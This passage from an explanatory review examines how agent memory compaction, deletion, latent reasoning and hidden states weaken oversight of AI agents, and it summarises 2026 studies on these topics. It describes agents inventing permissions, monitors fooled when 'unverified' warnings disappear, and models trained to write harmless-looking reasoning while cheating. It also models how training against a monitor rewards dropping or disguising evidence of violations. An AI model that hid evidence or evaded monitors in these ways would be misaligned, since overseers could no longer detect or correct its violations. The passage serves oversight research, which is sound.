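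An agent may be able to look up a missing rule if the software has archived the original text. But *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that an agent has little reason to look if it doesn't know what compaction removed. Some systems tell the agent that a summary has replaced its earlier history, but the agent must still guess what is missing.

A more reliable remedy is to exempt the rules from compaction. Chen had the software store each rule separately and reinsert it word for word after every compaction. This added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero, and agents still completed 99 per cent of the permitted actions in a separate test. But someone must first identify the rule, and it must be explicit enough to quote.

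Protecting the rules would make the accounts agent less likely to pay invoice 17. It would do little to help an auditor investigate a payment the agent had already made, because the missing approval is a fact about one invoice, which the software would not treat as a rule.

### When a summary adds instructions

A summary can also contain things that were never in the history. *Wait...what was I doing?* describes a summary as a new text that restates the agent's situation in another voice, which can change what looks settled or important. The agent usually has nothing to compare the summary with, so it may follow an invented instruction as readily as a real one.

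Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, measured how often agents invent permissions and restrictions in the summaries they write for themselves. The agents worked on simulated office and coding tasks, and a separate ledger recorded which actions they could take and which needed approval. A simple program flagged some of the summaries, and two AI readers checked those. In a follow-up test on fresh versions of the tasks, the readers confirmed invented restrictions in 1.2 per cent of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4 per cent by gpt-oss-20b, and invented permissions in 0.1 and 1.3 per cent respectively. The true rates may be higher, because nobody read the summaries that the program had not flagged.

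In one run, a person approved renaming a folder and later withdrew the approval. The agent's summary recorded a conditional approval and left out the withdrawal. Chu restarted the agent from that summary four times, and it renamed the folder in two of them. When Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler, the agent did not rename the folder in any of four attempts.

Replacing the false permissions reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs across two sets of such restarts. Chu decided to combine the two sets only after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. For invented restrictions, the main planned test found no significant effect. The follow-up found one, but it disappeared when Chu left out certain tasks. False permissions are rarer than invented restrictions, but there is better evidence that they cause harm.

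The sentence "Some actions need approval" in the prompt encouraged some of the inventions, because the agents often guessed which actions it meant. Chu replaced it with a sentence saying that only actions named in the rules or the user's request needed approval. On new tasks, the share of summaries containing invented restrictions fell from 1.8 to 0.3 per cent, and the agents asked for the approvals they did need about as often as before. This fix depends on the rules and the request listing every approval requirement, and in a real company they may not.

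*Prune the Summary, Not the History* traces ordinary task failures to the same source. It examined 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 called for decisions or next steps as well as a record of events. An agent then attempted 90 tasks in simulated phone and computer apps, three times each. Of the 35 failed runs that could be analysed, 29 failed because the agent carried out a particular entry in its summary. In 22 of those cases, nothing the agent had read supported the entry, and in 3 the evidence contradicted it.

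In one later example, the user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The log had a yes-or-no answer for each habit, so the agent should have changed the meditation entry to "no". The summary recorded the request as a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the line. These failures were mistakes in doing the task, and none broke a safety rule.

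The paper's remedy is to check every entry against its source. Software splits the summary into entries and retrieves the relevant tool results. A separate model then estimates the probability that each entry came from those results or the previous summary. The software deletes any entry that scores below 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. Across two benchmarks and two agent models, this raised the share of tasks the agent solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points.

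Entries with a source were correct only slightly more often than entries without one (92.2 per cent against 90.6 per cent). The judge also tended to delete too much, and recognised only 64.2 per cent of the entries that had a source. For the accounts agent, the check could remove an invented claim that a manager had approved every invoice, but it could not restore the missing approval on invoice 17 because it only deletes.

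### What a monitor loses

A monitor that reads the full log can check a summary against the events it describes. Many monitors see only the summary or a stored note, often because the full history would take too long to read. They then have to rely on that account of the evidence, and a small change in it can reverse their decision.

Hu's *Silence Is Endorsement* tests what happens when such a note no longer shows that a claim is unchecked. Eleven models acted as monitors and decided whether to approve 40 risky actions and 16 safe ones. The risky actions, such as giving a contractor access to company data, would be acceptable only with proper authorisation. In one version, the note stated that a planning agent had asserted the action was authorised, and it marked the claim "UNVERIFIED". In another, it stated only that the action was authorised.

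The effect of losing the warning is the difference between two approval rates:

Δ = p(warning lost) − p(warning visible)

Average approval of the risky actions rose from 5 to 60 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B (Δ = 55 percentage points) and from 9 to 98 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B. When the note said that someone had verified the authorisation, the monitors approved the actions at almost the same rates as when the claim was unmarked, 61 per cent for Llama and 98 per cent for Qwen.

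Other monitors approved most risky actions even when the warning was shown. Mistral-7B approved all of them with or without it, so its Δ of zero is not evidence of reliability. Removing the "unverified" note also removed the name of the claim's source, the planning agent. In a further test on Qwen2.5-14B, approval was still 87 per cent when the note named a source but did not say that the claim was unchecked, which suggests that the explicit warning accounted for most of the difference in approval.

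Hu also tested whether ordinary software loses the warning on its own. Five summarising models dropped the warning's meaning in 10 to 13 per cent of their summaries, and models that compressed notes for long-term memory dropped it in 36 to 90 per cent. When Hu passed the notes through both steps, the monitors' approval of risky actions rose from 0–5 per cent to 57–81 per cent.

Although that pipeline used small models, a better summariser only partly solved the problem. It kept the wording of the warning in 98 per cent of cases, but the monitors still approved 43 to 48 per cent of the risky actions. The summaries often stated the authorisation first and put the warning in a separate sentence at the end, where it was no longer clear which claim the warning applied to.

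The same thing could happen to invoice 17. Suppose a supplier claims that a manager approved the payment by telephone, and the accounts agent notes that it hasn't checked. If the agent later summarises this as "approval given by telephone", the summary would leave out that the claim was unchecked. Checking the summary against the agent's history for sources would probably not catch the omission, because every word in the summary could come from that history.

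Telling monitors to reject unverified claims worked for some models but not others. It removed the effect in Qwen2.5-14B, but it made Llama-3.1-8B refuse nearly all the safe requests, including those with verified authorisation. Hu recommends attaching a separate field to each claim that records its status, which the monitor would read before deciding. The study did not build or test such a system.

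Monitors are also poor at noticing invented rules in a summary. In a small test by Chu, two models looked for unsupported permissions and restrictions in agents' reasoning, summaries and actions. They scored between 0.36 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The labels were unreliable and the monitors were small, so the result is weak evidence about stronger monitors, but it does show that a monitor with access to a summary may still be unable to judge it.

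An agent can make any of these errors without intending to deceive anyone, so a missing warning or approval is weak evidence of concealment on its own.

### Compaction that the customer cannot read

All the checks so far depend on someone reading the summary. Customers of OpenAI's compaction service cannot do this because the service returns an encrypted item. The item carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" and can also contain the descriptions of tools that the customer added during the conversation.

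A customer that keeps a full log can still confirm that the agent saw the empty approval field on invoice 17. But it cannot read the item to find out whether the agent kept that fact, kept the approval rule, or added a permission that nobody gave. The customer can ask the agent, but it will get only the agent's own account.

OpenAI does not say in its compaction guide whether its staff or monitoring systems can decrypt and read these items. Nor does it say whether they contain ordinary written summaries or something else. OpenAI could read the compaction summaries from its own training runs, since it inspected them in reports that Chu cites, but that doesn't establish what it can or does read when a customer uses the service.

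OpenAI says the service is compatible with zero data retention, an arrangement under which it does not keep a customer's data, if the customer turns storage off. If the customer kept no log either, an investigator might find no readable record from either party.

### If memory stops being text

People with the key can still read an encrypted summary, but some possible forms of memory would be hard for anyone to read. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor et al., 2026), a UK AISI report, judges that future systems could undermine oversight if they used vector memory or kept updating their weights between sessions. Today's systems store memories and communicate with one another in text, which helps people check them.

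A vector memory stores information as lists of numbers that a model can use directly. A reviewer can read a text note and see that it doesn't mention approvals, but they have to interpret a list of numbers first, for instance with a probe. A probe tests only for the facts its designers chose, so a reviewer who relies on one may miss an unexpected problem that they might have noticed in a text note.

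Continual weight updates would make the record even harder to separate from the agent. If the accounts agent learned from one day's invoices by changing its weights, an overseer would have no separate note about the invoices to read, delete or compare with an earlier version. The model making later payments would also differ slightly from the one the developer tested before release.

Taylor and colleagues based these judgements on interviews with 25 experts, a literature review and their own analysis. The judgements are forecasts and, unlike the compaction studies, don't measure how much a monitor would lose. The report calls methods for examining a model's internal state promising but still too immature to make up for losses elsewhere, although some developers have begun to use simple probes in production.

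The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning models, which reason in their internal state instead of in text, will become dominant. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which accompanies the report, warns that if these models replaced today's, one of the strongest current sources of oversight would disappear. An agent built on one might still write notes for its overseers, but it would no longer need the notes to continue its work.

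## Where does information go after it leaves the visible record, and can it be read there?

When an agent drops an item from its working context, some of the item's influence usually remains in summaries, plans, caches or later behaviour. This remaining influence is called *residue*. For example, the accounts agent may already have used the empty approval field on invoice 17 in a plan, a summary or a decision about the supplier. An overseer may be able to recover the dropped fact from its residue, but residue also allows the agent to keep acting on something that its readable record no longer contains.

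### Why deleting an item does not undo its influence

A language model computes each new token from the tokens before it. Once the agent has read the empty field, everything it writes may depend on that field, and so may the later entries in its KV cache. Deleting the field from the text doesn't recompute the later text or cache entries.

Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, propose a strict criterion for forgetting. They compare the agent with a hypothetical twin that goes through the same session but never sees the item. The agent's state R, which includes its KV cache, working memory and unfinished plans, changes at each step:

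Rₜ = F(Rₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here oₜ is what the agent observes at step t, and F stands for everything that the model and the surrounding software do with it. The twin's state follows the same rule, except that the item is missing from the observation that first contained it. A forgetting operation U is exact if

U(R, z) = R*

where z is the item, R is the agent's final state and R* is the twin's. If the model samples its words at random, even identical agents will behave differently by chance. In that case, the agent and the twin need only have nearly the same probabilities of future behaviour.

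The criterion also determines how many steps the software must recompute to forget an item exactly. The agent and the twin are identical until the item arrives at step τ, so the software can reuse the states before then. From step τ on, any state may carry the item's influence. Unless the software can trace that influence token by token, it has to recompute every step from τ to the last step, T, which is T − τ + 1 steps. If the accounts agent read the empty field at step 170 of a 400-step task, the software would have to recompute 231 steps.

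Yao and colleagues tested several ways of forgetting on 280 sessions adapted from three agent benchmarks, mainly with the model Llama-3.1-8B. In each session, the item to be forgotten entered through a stored memory or a tool result, and the model then used it in an answer and often in a summary or plan. Deployed systems forget by deleting the stored memory record, but the item leaked into the agent's later answers, tool calls or memory notes equally often with or without this deletion, in 86, 97 and 100 per cent of sessions on the three benchmarks.

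Telling the agent to forget the item seemed to work better, with leakage between 0 and 72 per cent on a single follow-up task. But when the experimenters tried six different prompts on a smaller set of sessions, the agent revealed the item in every session. Asking the agent what it was supposed to forget was enough to reveal the item in at least 87 per cent of those sessions.

A further test checked whether a revoked preference still influenced behaviour. The user ruled out one of two nearly equivalent providers and later revoked that preference, and the agent then had to choose between them. An agent that started again without ever seeing the preference avoided the provider in 32 per cent of runs. After the experimenters deleted the memory record, the agent that had seen the preference avoided the provider in every run and never stated the reason.

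| What the experimenters did | Sessions that leaked the item | Runs that avoided the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86–100% | 100% |
| Deleted the memory record | 86–100% | 100% |
| Told the agent to forget | 0–72% | 100% |
| Removed the original source but kept summaries and plans | 39–94% | 80% |
| Removed all matching text and rebuilt the context | 0% | 100% |
| Restarted the session without the item | 0% | 32% |
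| Replayed the session from just before the item | 0% | 32% |

Removing all matching text stopped the leaks but didn't change the agent's choice, because the agent had paraphrased the preference in its notes. When the experimenters added the excluded brand's name to the list of text to remove, the rate fell to 35 per cent. To do this, they had to know in advance which words expressed the preference.

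A monitor that searched these agents' output for the preference would have found nothing, because the influence showed up only in comparison with an agent that had never seen it. If the accounts agent had dropped the missing approval from its context but still handled that supplier's later invoices differently from its twin, that difference would also be residue, even if nothing in the record mentioned it.

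Deleting the item's own entries from the KV cache doesn't solve the problem either. In a smaller test, the item still leaked in 13, 63 and 93 per cent of sessions on the three benchmarks, because the model had computed the surrounding entries while attending to it. The deletion also damaged the agent, whose actions differed more from the twin's than when nothing was deleted (0.47 against 0.38, where 0 means identical). An agent that learns to evict cache entries, like the one in *Neural Garbage Collection*, may therefore retain traces of a block it has evicted.

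Compaction to text leaves fewer places for removed information to survive. If the software starts a fresh context from a written summary, the model computes a new cache from the summary and any other retained text, so the cache can carry only what that text contains. A reader can inspect all of that text, although paraphrased information may be hard to recognise.

Yao and colleagues recommend returning to the last state before the item arrived and replaying the rest of the session without it. This matched a full restart in every test while recomputing about a ninth as many tokens. With the same random seeds, it reproduced the restarted agent's output token for token in all 450 comparisons. The method requires a record of which items contributed to which later ones, and tools that can run again from a saved copy of their environment. It can't reverse a payment already sent or predict what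 a person would have typed if the session had gone differently.

### Other records that imply the dropped fact

Replay removes one item, but other records may still imply it. Someone investigating invoice 17 might find a message that the only manager who could approve payments was on leave that week. Together, the message and the payment record suggest that an approval was missing, though neither contains that fact.

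In *MEMCUT*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how often facts survive in this way. They wrote 456 secrets into 15 fictional conversations averaging 2,893 turns. Each secret has a direct disclosure and about eight ordinary messages that together imply it without stating it. In one example, a user asks an assistant to forget that the company hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. A reader could still work this out from separate messages that show who hired the firm, who owns it, whom the owner married and what job the spouse has.

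Making the assistant forget a secret requires deleting the disclosure and at least one message from every combination of messages that implies the secret. Each secret has about 16 such combinations, but they overlap, so three well-chosen deletions are enough on average, and no secret needs more than five.

The benchmark scores each deletion in two ways. *Native recovery* is how often the assistant answers a question about the secret using its own memory search. *Residual recovery* is how often the same model answers when given every surviving record connected to the secret. In a system that stored each turn unchanged, deleting the disclosure cut native recovery from 91–95 per cent to 57–60 per cent, but residual recovery was still at least 96 per cent.

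Zhang and colleagues then had a language model choose ten more turns to delete from 20 candidates that the memory search had found. Residual recovery was still 39 to 76 per cent across five memory designs and four models. The main problem was that the search found only about half of the relevant messages, since many shared names with the request but few of its words. Even deleting all 20 candidates left residual recovery at 43 to 51 per cent in two of the designs and 66 to 72 per cent in a third.

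An overseer could easily be misled by the assistant's own answers. The share of recoverable secrets that its memory search misses is

(residual − native) / residual

With one model and the turn-by-turn store, residual recovery after the extra deletions was 44.3 per cent and native recovery was 10.3 per cent, so the search missed about 77 per cent of what the model could still work out. Testing forgetting by questioning the assistant would therefore greatly overstate how much it had forgotten.

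Residual recovery is a generous measure because the model is given only the relevant records, while an auditor would have to find them among thousands of turns. The researchers also designed the trails of evidence, and they leave the question of how often such trails occur naturally to studies of deployed systems.

A different test gives a more favourable result for deletion. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, planted random codes in users' conversations, deleted them, and then tried to make the agent repeat them. For each layer of memory, such as the original messages or the summaries, they calculated a *Forgetting Residue Score*, the share of attempts in which the agent reproduced a deleted code from that layer. Their main figure is the highest score among the layers.

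When the system deleted only the original message, agents could still reproduce about 20 per cent of the codes from summaries, roughly the same as with no deletion. That share fell to zero when the system also removed the codes from the summaries, whether by rewriting the summaries from cleaned text, cutting the affected parts or replacing the code with a marker. This part of the study used 50 conversations per setting.

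The zero is compatible with the MemCut results because nobody can infer a random code from other records, so removing every copy is enough. The fact that an approval is missing is harder to erase, since the payment, the manager's calendar and the supplier's messages may all contain evidence of it. Chen and colleagues also counted only exact repetitions, which they note would miss a fact the agent had paraphrased.

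### Facts stored in the agent's surroundings

An agent with no memory can still use its surroundings to keep track of information. *On Memory Mechanism in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Asher and colleagues, 2019) calls this *state-based bookkeeping* and illustrates it with two cooperating agents. One agent, the mover, starts at position 0 on a line and can advance up to five positions at a time. Its target is one of positions 11 to 14, but it doesn't know which. The other agent knows the target but can send only the signal A or B at each step.

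Two signals are enough to pick out one of four targets, but the mover has to combine them, and its rule for choosing a move can use only its current position and the latest signal. A computer search found a rule that works anyway:

| Signals | Position after the first | Position after the second | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| A, B | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| B, A | 5 | 9 | 13 |
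| B, B | 5 | 10 | 14 |

After the first signal, the mover's position records which signal it received. After the second, its position records both signals, and the mover then always moves four places. It reaches the target in three steps, as quickly as an agent with a memory could.

Zhou and colleagues suggest making movement slightly random, which would scramble the information stored in exact positions. They expect longer patterns of behaviour to survive this noise better, at least when two agents with memories use those patterns to communicate.

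An observer who saw the mover stop at position 7 or 8 would see ordinary progress towards the targets, because only the rule that reads the position treats 7 and 8 differently. A language-model agent has much richer surroundings, including files and messages, which remain when its working context is cleared. For example, the accounts agent could rediscover the missing approval by reopening invoice 17. The full log helps in these cases because it records every file the agent wrote or opened, but a monitor may not know what a particular file meant to the agent.

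### What agents store without being asked

Recurrent networks such as the LSTM keep their memory in a hidden state instead of in text. Developers reward them only for doing the task, but the networks often learn to store facts that help with it.

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained several kinds of recurrent network to find a treasure in a T-shaped maze. A clue at the start shows which way to turn at the far end, and the agent must remember it along a corridor of 50 positions. The researchers compared the hidden state with the agent's ideal *belief*, the probability of each possible situation given everything the agent has observed. Their measure was mutual information, which is the number of bits that the hidden state h provides about the belief b:

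I(h; b) = E[log₂ (p(h, b) / (p(h) p(b)))]

The value is zero when the two are unrelated. In this maze it can't exceed log₂ 102, or about 6.7 bits, because a successful agent visits 102 situations equally often. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, although beliefs were not part of their reward. No network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

The researchers then added variables that changed at random and had no effect on the reward. As training went on, the hidden state carried more information about the maze and less, though still some, about these variables. With four such variables, the network still held more information about them than about the maze, because they varied so much.

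Agents can store facts about other agents in the same way. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents to cook soup with partners in a simulated kitchen. Some partners were quick at preparing ingredients and slow at serving, and others were the reverse. The trained agent could assign its partner to either job, so it benefited from working out which one the partner did better.

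The researchers tried to read the partner's speeds from the agent's hidden state. At the start of an episode, they did no better than a baseline built on random data, but their accuracy rose as the agent watched its partner work. The agents stored facts about their partners mainly when they could use those facts. Accuracy was highest for agents that had trained with many partners and could assign the jobs, and much lower for agents that met the same range of partners but had no say in what the partners did.

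These were small networks in simple games, so the results are only a rough guide to language models. An agent rewarded only for completed payments would have little reason to keep track of the missing approval. An agent that kept steering its reports away from invoice 17 would need some trace of what to avoid, and that trace might be readable, but an agent that dropped the fact once and never used it again wouldn't need one.

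### How to interpret a failed probe

To build a probe for missing approvals, researchers would first collect runs in which they knew whether each invoice had been approved. They would record the hidden state h, a list of numbers, at a chosen point in each run. They would then fit weights w and a constant c so that

w · h + c

is high when the approval is missing and low when it is present. Finally, they would test the probe on new runs, because a probe with enough weights can fit accidental patterns in the runs used to build it.

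If a probe works on new runs, the hidden state contains the fact in a form the probe can read. When a probe fails, the agent may have lost the fact or may now store it differently. If a probe built on runs before compaction failed on runs after compaction, that result alone would not show which had happened.

Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, faced this problem with a recurrent network that steered a simulated drone through traffic. In some flights, a supervisor briefly took control and then handed it back. To find out how much information about the flight the network still stored after the interruption, they compared each interrupted flight with an uninterrupted one that began identically.

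They fitted a linear probe to each quantity of interest, such as the drone's position, using uninterrupted flights from 250 random starting conditions and testing on 250 others. They scaled each quantity to a standard deviation of 1 and scored the probe as

D = 1 − RMSE²

where RMSE is the root-mean-square error. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores about 0. The drone's current position scored 0.80 to 0.86. Its position and the distance to the nearest aircraft 30 steps earlier still scored 0.55 to 0.64, so the network had stored some of its history.

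Conrad and colleagues used two kinds of probe to distinguish lost information from information stored in a different form. The *reference probe* is fitted to uninterrupted flights, so its score can fall on interrupted flights just because the network stores the same information differently. They estimated the extra error from this mismatch, subtracted it, and called the result the corrected gap. The *within-arm probe* is fitted to the interrupted flights themselves, so it can learn the changed form of storage.

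Suppose a reference probe scores 0.80 on uninterrupted flights and 0.50 on interrupted ones, and a new probe fitted to the interrupted flights scores 0.75. Most of the drop would then come from a change in how the network stores the information, and only the remaining 0.05 could come from lost information. If the new probe also scored 0.50, the information would probably be gone or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

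In the drone study, most gaps were still positive after the correction, so interruptions did make information harder to recover. The gaps were largest for past events and the drone's next command, and smaller for current conditions, probably because the drone could observe those again. The missing approval on invoice 17 is also a past event for an agent that has moved on to later invoices.

Probes can detect information in the network's state, but they can't establish whether the agent uses it. To test whether it does, Conrad and colleagues copied the state from an interrupted flight into the matching uninterrupted flight, leaving the drone's physical position and current observation unchanged. The collision rate after handback rose by 4.6 per cent, so the altered state affected the drone's behaviour.

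Even the within-arm probe can't prove that information is gone. Conrad and colleagues note that a low score means only that a linear probe couldn't recover the information, and they recommend trying nonlinear probes. An overseer should therefore treat a successful probe as good evidence that an agent still has a fact, and a failed one as much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

### Reasoning that is never written

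A model with *latent reasoning* feeds its final hidden state at each step directly back in as the next input, instead of choosing a token and using that token as the input. After several steps, it returns to ordinary text and writes the answer. This takes fewer steps than written reasoning, but it leaves no text between the question and the answer for a person to read.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested how much monitors lose. They gave models mathematics problems and everyday-knowledge questions, sometimes with a hint in which the user suggested an answer. A model counted as relying on the hint if the hint changed its answer to the suggested one. Monitors saw only the version with the hint and had to detect whether the model had relied on it.

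The study compared models that wrote out their reasoning, models that reasoned in hidden states and models that answered immediately. It measured each monitor by AUROC, the probability that the monitor scores a random case of hint reliance higher than a random case without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection.

Latent reasoning didn't always make hint reliance harder to detect. A probe on the model's internal activity as it wrote the answer was the best monitor in most comparisons. On a new set of mathematics problems, the probe scored 0.91 for the model with written reasoning, compared with 0.89 for the best text monitor. It scored 0.87 and 0.85 for two latent-reasoning models, so it did only slightly worse when the reasoning was latent.

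The results were less encouraging on a new set of everyday-knowledge questions. The probe scored 0.76 for the model with written reasoning and 0.74 for one latent-reasoning model, but only 0.53 for the other, barely better than chance. The probe for that model had scored about 0.25 higher on questions like those used to build it, so a developer who tested it only on such questions would have badly overestimated it.

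Written reasoning was much more useful for mathematics than for the other questions. When a model relied on a hint in mathematics, its final answer contradicted its last calculation 79 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent otherwise. On everyday-knowledge questions, the model could usually write plausible support for the suggested answer, and its reasoning and answer mismatched in only 26 per cent of cases. When Ferreira and colleagues created a mismatch by swapping in reasoning from another question, the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82. A monitor that reads the accounts agent's reasoning has the same difficulty if the agent can write a plausible case for paying invoice 17.

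The researchers trained one small base model, with a billion parameters, to rely on hints. All the hints contained the correct answer, and none of the trained models had an incentive to hide their use of them. Earlier work found that removing the latent steps doesn't reduce accuracy on this kind of everyday-knowledge question, so those steps may have contained little reasoning to read. The study shows that latent reasoning does not necessarily defeat a monitor with access to the model's internals. A customer who can see only the model's text would still lose the written reasoning.

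### When written reasoning no longer shows misconduct

A model can also produce readable reasoning that gives no sign of what it is doing. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026), a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, deliberately trained open models to do this. The models worked on programming tasks, and their reward depended on both the task result and a monitor that read their reasoning. One set of tasks could be solved honestly, while in the other only cheating could earn the reward. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat.

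Linear probes on the models' hidden states during this reasoning still caught a large share of the cheating after the text monitor had stopped catching it, so the hidden states still carried information about the cheating when the text did not. The study also found that cheating made the hidden states during the reasoning less closely related to those during the answer.

A probe that flagged every run would have perfect recall, so a developer would also need to know how many honest runs the probes flagged. The training put pressure only on the written reasoning, so the result doesn't show that probes would still work if the reward also depended on them. Ferreira and colleagues note that earlier researchers found attacks that obscure hidden activity from probes.

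### Translating hidden activity into text

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between reading words and producing them. Unlike a probe, an *activation verbaliser* produces an open-ended description of these activations, so a reader might notice something nobody thought to test for.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one way to train a verbaliser in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their system uses two language models. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation a into a text description d. The second, the reconstructor, sees only that description and tries to produce the original activation:

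a → d → â

Reinforcement learning trains both models together to make the reconstruction â as close as possible to the activation a. Leaving important information out of a description makes the activation harder to rebuild, so training rewards the verbaliser for including it. People therefore don't need to label activations with their correct meanings, which are usually unknown. By the researchers' measurements, the descriptions became more informative during training.

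At invoice 17, a verbaliser might produce a description such as "a required approval is missing", even if the agent never wrote this. That would be useful to a monitor, and Anthropic has used the method when auditing its own models. But training rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor recover the activation accurately, whether or not they explain it accurately. A description could leave out the missing approval if that detail barely affects the activation, or include a plausible statement that helps the reconstructor but misleads a human reader.

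Ferreira and colleagues found that two simpler translation methods failed on everyday-knowledge questions. One, called the logit lens, uses the model's own output layer to find the words closest to a hidden state. The other is a decoder trained to turn each latent step into a written one. On mathematics problems, both often recovered numbers from the calculation, and the logit lens helped a monitor about as much as written reasoning did. On everyday-knowledge questions, the decoder produced the same kind of uninformative phrase about "People" at every step, and the logit lens produced mostly unreadable fragments. The probe could still detect hint reliance in those models, so the translations had left out information present in the hidden states. A description of the accounts agent's activity that didn't mention the missing approval would therefore be weak evidence that the agent had lost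 the fact.

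## Would training reward an agent for concealing evidence?

A developer could train the accounts agent with a reward for paying invoices and a penalty whenever a monitor flags a violation. The agent might then learn to follow the approval rule or to drop evidence of violations. Which one earns more reward depends largely on what the monitor can see.

### A small model of the incentive

Suppose training scores each run as

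expected reward = G − P × q

where G is the reward from the task, P is the penalty for a flag and q is the chance that the monitor flags the run. To keep the numbers simple, let G be 0 for an agent that follows the rule. Paying invoice 17 without approval gains 0.3, perhaps because the agent doesn't have to wait for the manager, and the penalty is 1. If the empty approval field stays in the agent's memory, a monitor that reads the memory flags the run 80 per cent of the time. If the agent drops the field, the monitor flags the run only 10 per cent of the time.

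| What the agent does | Monitor reads only the agent's memory | Monitor reads the full log |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks the rule and keeps the evidence | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 |
| Breaks the rule and drops the evidence | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 |

When the monitor sees only the memory, the agent scores highest by breaking the rule and dropping the evidence. Following the rule scores highest when the monitor reads the full log, because dropping the evidence from memory doesn't change what the monitor sees.

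These numbers are invented, but the comparison works with any others. A hidden violation beats compliance whenever q is below G/P, which is 30 per cent here. The developer could remove the incentive by catching more than 30 per cent of hidden violations or by raising the penalty above 3.

Larger penalties work less well if the monitor also flags innocent runs. If it flags a compliant run with probability f, compliance scores −P × f, and the penalty deters hidden violations only when

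P × (q − f) > G.

With q = 0.1 and f = 0.05, the penalty would have to exceed 6. If the monitor flags hidden violations no more often than compliant runs, no penalty is large enough.

Dropping information can also reduce the agent's later reward. If the reduction is c, a hidden violation scores 0.2 − c, and compliance scores higher once c exceeds 0.2. The accounts agent doesn't need the missing approval to pay invoices 18 to 40, so c is close to zero. c would be larger if the agent later had to answer the supplier's questions about the payment. Then the agent might score best by keeping the fact in a form that the monitor overlooks, if it could write one. Under this model, agents will therefore drop evidence they no longer need and disguise the rest.

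*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the same kind of training, in which an agent earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If violations still increase reward on average, Baum argues, training favours agents that treat safety rules as obstacles. Further training can then make an agent less safe by making it better at evading the monitor. Baum also doubts that separate alignment training would fix this, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart could learn to follow the rules in only one of them.

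An incentive of this kind has an effect only if the agent sometimes tries the rewarded behaviour, since reinforcement learning can't strengthen something that never happens. Ordinary compaction makes this likely, because it often drops details by accident. Suppose that training compares 16 attempts at a time and scores each one against the group's average, as *Neural Garbage Collection* does. Eight attempts follow the rule, six break it and keep the evidence, and two break it and happen to lose the evidence. Using the expected scores from the table, the group's average is −0.16, so the three kinds of attempt score:

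- following the rule: +0.16
- breaking it and keeping the evidence: −0.34
- breaking it and losing the evidence: +0.36

At this stage, both compliance and hidden violations become more common, and the developer sees the number of flags fall. Once the open violations are gone, a group might contain 14 compliant attempts and two hidden violations. The average score is now 0.025, so compliance scores slightly below average and hidden violations score 0.175 above it. Training then moves the agent away from compliance, without the agent having to plan any of this.

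### Three kinds of training that could remove evidence

A developer could train for concealment directly by rewarding the agent when its memory contains no trace of a chosen kind of evidence. Researchers might do this to build a *model organism*, a model deliberately trained to have a fault so that they can test detection methods on it. A dishonest company might do it to mislead auditors.

A developer could also accidentally cause concealment by including a monitor's verdict in the reward to discourage violations. If training involves no monitor, as in the nine training schemes compared earlier, the agent loses evidence only when the evidence doesn't help with the task.

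Each kind of training should make different items disappear:

| Item in the agent's memory | Training aimed at concealment | Monitor's verdict in the reward | No monitor in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing approval that the agent no longer needs | Disappears | Disappears if the monitor tends to flag it | Disappears when space is short |
| Missing approval that the agent will need later | Disappears or becomes disguised | Disappears or becomes disguised if the penalty outweighs its usefulness | Stays |
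| Late but valid approval that the agent no longer needs | Stays if there is room | Disappears if the monitor tends to flag it by mistake | Disappears when space is short |

Evidence the agent still needs is the most informative of these items. An agent trained without a monitor has every reason to keep it, so if it regularly went missing, something in training had probably penalised keeping it. The late but valid approval helps identify a monitor's influence, because an agent trained on a monitor's verdicts also learns from the monitor's mistakes.

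Training without a monitor can still produce a systematic habit of omission. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study traits that the reward doesn't target but that spread because they tend to occur in successful runs. Their mathematical description of this process turns out to be the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in the average level of a trait z as

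change in z = Cov(w, z) / average w

where w is success and Cov(w, z) measures how far success and the trait rise and fall together. Suppose half of the accounts agent's runs leave approvals out of the summary. Of these, 80 per cent succeed, perhaps because the summary has more room for payment details, compared with 60 per cent of the other runs. The covariance is 0.05 and average success is 0.7, so the share of runs that omit approvals rises by 0.05/0.7, from 50 to about 57 per cent. That is the result of a single round in which successful runs multiply in proportion to their reward. Real training is more complicated, but Soubki and colleagues found that their estimates closely matched the changes they measured in language models.

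This agent would fail to mention approvals as often when they were present as when they were missing, whether or not anyone was checking. An overseer who found that it never mentioned them might still suspect concealment.

### What happened when OpenAI trained against a monitor

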